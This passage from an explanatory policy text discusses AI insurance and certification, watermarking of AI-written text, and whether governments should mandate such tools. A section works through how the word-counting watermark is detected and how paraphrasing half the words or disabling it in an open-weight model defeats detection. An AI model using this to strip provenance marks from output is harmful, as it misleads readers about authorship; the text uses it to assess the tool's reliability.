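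To offer a discount for using a test, an insurer needs to know how much the test reduces claims. Car insurers have decades of accident records, but records of AI incidents are short and patchy, and the models behind last year's claims may no longer be in use. An insurer that can't estimate the benefit of a test will probably offer a small discount or exclude the risk from the policy.

Accountants and insurers are trying to create a test that both insurers and customers will accept. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint certification for AI systems and agents. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from these systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

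The certification has two parts. The first is a SOC 2 examination, which many software companies already use, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The second, AIUC-1, adds technical tests of AI agents, which testers repeat every quarter, according to Desai. When a product's underlying model changes several times a year, quarterly tests suit it much better than a yearly inspection. The certification also uses existing skills, since accountants know how to sample records and security testers know how to attack software.

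A shared certificate can also make checking affordable. If 100 business customers each required their own $500,000 audit of the same supplier, the audits would cost $50 million in total. One audit that they all accepted would cost $5,000 per customer. A customer can then make the certificate a condition of the contract, as many already do with SOC 2 reports. Large buyers have the most influence, and a government can set conditions on what it buys without passing a new law. Chile, for example, already asks for an evaluation of fairness metrics when public bodies buy AI.

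The certificate covers business risk, which overlaps only partly with risk to the public. Insurers and customers care about leaked data, wrong refunds and lawsuits. If a model helped someone make a weapon, the harm could far exceed any policy's limit, and victims might not be able to prove which model had helped. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million has no financial reason to prevent the other $190 million of damage in a $200 million disaster. Insurance is therefore more promising for the everyday faults of AI agents than for the catastrophic risks that the Illinois law and the Accord address.

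### Watermarking

Watermarking AI output is a useful example of a tool that governments backed early, before anyone knew whether it was reliable. Bucknall also questions what it was meant to achieve. The purpose matters because it affects which errors are acceptable. A researcher estimating how much of the internet is AI-written can accept some false alarms, but a school that punishes students for using AI cannot.

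#### Detection by counting favoured words

One well-known method marks text by slightly changing the model's choice of words (strictly, tokens). Before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, then makes the words in one half a little more likely. When several words would fit equally well, the model tends to pick one from the favoured half, and the reader doesn't notice.

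A detector with the same key recreates the division for each word and counts the favoured ones. Ordinary text should contain about half. For *n* words of which *g* are favoured, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, then

*z* = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2.

Unmarked text would reach that count about once in 70,000 tries. This is strong evidence, though a company that scanned a million human-written passages would still wrongly flag about 14.

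#### How rewriting weakens the signal

Now suppose someone replaces half of the 200 words at random. A replacement has an even chance of being favoured. The surviving words also lose their signal if the word before them has changed, because the detector then divides the vocabulary differently. Only about a quarter of the words, 50, keep both themselves and their predecessor. At the original rate of 65%, about 32.5 of these are favoured, and so are about 75 of the other 150. The total is 107.5, which gives

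*z* = 7.5 / √50 ≈ 1.1.

Unmarked text scores that high about one time in seven, so the detector can no longer distinguish marked text from unmarked text. A longer passage would help, because *z* grows with the square root of the length. With the same amount of rewriting, the text would need 3,200 words for *z* to return to 4.2. If another model rewords everything, a longer passage doesn't help, because almost no signal remains.

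Some text is hard to watermark even before anyone rewrites it, because a model has little choice of words when it quotes a law or writes a standard line of code. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also turn the watermark off. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Making the watermark key public would let forgers mark human writing as AI-generated, but keeping it secret means outsiders depend on the developer to run the detector.

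#### Legal duties and actual use

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way so that software can detect it as artificial. For certain systems already on the market before August 2, 2026, the requirement has applied only since December 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament timeline. It is too early to judge the effect.

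The article requires an outcome but lets providers choose the technique, such as a watermark or a label in the file's metadata. The marks have to be reliable and robust only as far as is technically feasible. This flexibility avoids forcing companies to use one weak method, but the feasibility limit lets a provider argue that a mark which disappears after paraphrasing is the best anyone can do. For text, that may well be true.

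The American government took a softer approach under President Biden. It listed content labelling among its measures against the risks of AI-generated material, and NIST launched a challenge to develop better ways of detecting it. Paying for research makes sense when a tool is unreliable, but it gives companies no reason to use the results.

Google was already watermarking text from Gemini in 2024, but coverage across the industry is uneven. A detector for Google's watermark can't recognise text from other companies' models, so a teacher or newspaper would need access to many detectors. A company that watermarks its text while rivals don't may lose customers who want to hide their use of AI. A legal duty on all providers to watermark removes this disadvantage, except where customers can switch to an open-weight model.

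### Should governments require the tools?

The best argument for mandates is that developers won't pay for enough checking without them. If every developer has to buy an audit, none loses ground to a rival by buying one. Steady demand also lets suppliers train staff and improve their methods. Repeated use could produce the evidence that most governance tools lack. If someone records the incidents, yearly audits of the same companies would show which faults auditors missed the year before.

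If ten developers each bought a limited audit annually, at the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate, they would spend a total of only $3 million to $6 million a year. That could support a few specialist firms, but not much research into better tools. Business customers and high-risk uses could create a far larger market, which is one reason the European delay matters to suppliers.

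The main argument against mandates is that they can make a weak method permanent. Once a law accepts a test, companies have little reason to pay for a better one, and suppliers learn to produce the required document as cheaply as possible. This can last for decades. Fairness software still uses the four-fifths rule, a threshold from American guidelines of 1978. Similarly, if governments had required the early word-counting method of watermarking by name, every provider could have complied with a mark that paraphrasing removes, and some readers would have assumed that unmarked text was written by a person.

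Requiring an outcome leaves room for better methods, but someone has to decide whether a company has achieved the outcome. The EU left much of that decision to technical standards for high-risk systems, and the duties were delayed when the standards were late. Supporters of mandates can reply that the standards bodies, though late, might have produced even less without a deadline.

A reasonable compromise is to put into law the requirements that are unlikely to go out of date, such as auditors' access to systems, their independence and what they must publish, and to let technical bodies revise the test methods every year or so. Bucknall argues that this needs regular discussion between policymakers and technical experts, and gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The experts can propose ways to count the computing, but policymakers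 have to say how many models they want the rules to cover, and the experts may then need to change the method.

The Illinois act comes fairly close to this compromise, because it requires the audit and leaves the methods open. It would work better if audit reports also had to include the tests' known error rates. Reporting error rates would help with watermarking too. A provider could publish how often its detector finds marked text, before and after paraphrasing, and how often it wrongly flags human writing. The law could then accept an imperfect mark without letting anyone present it as reliable, and providers would have a reason to improve it.
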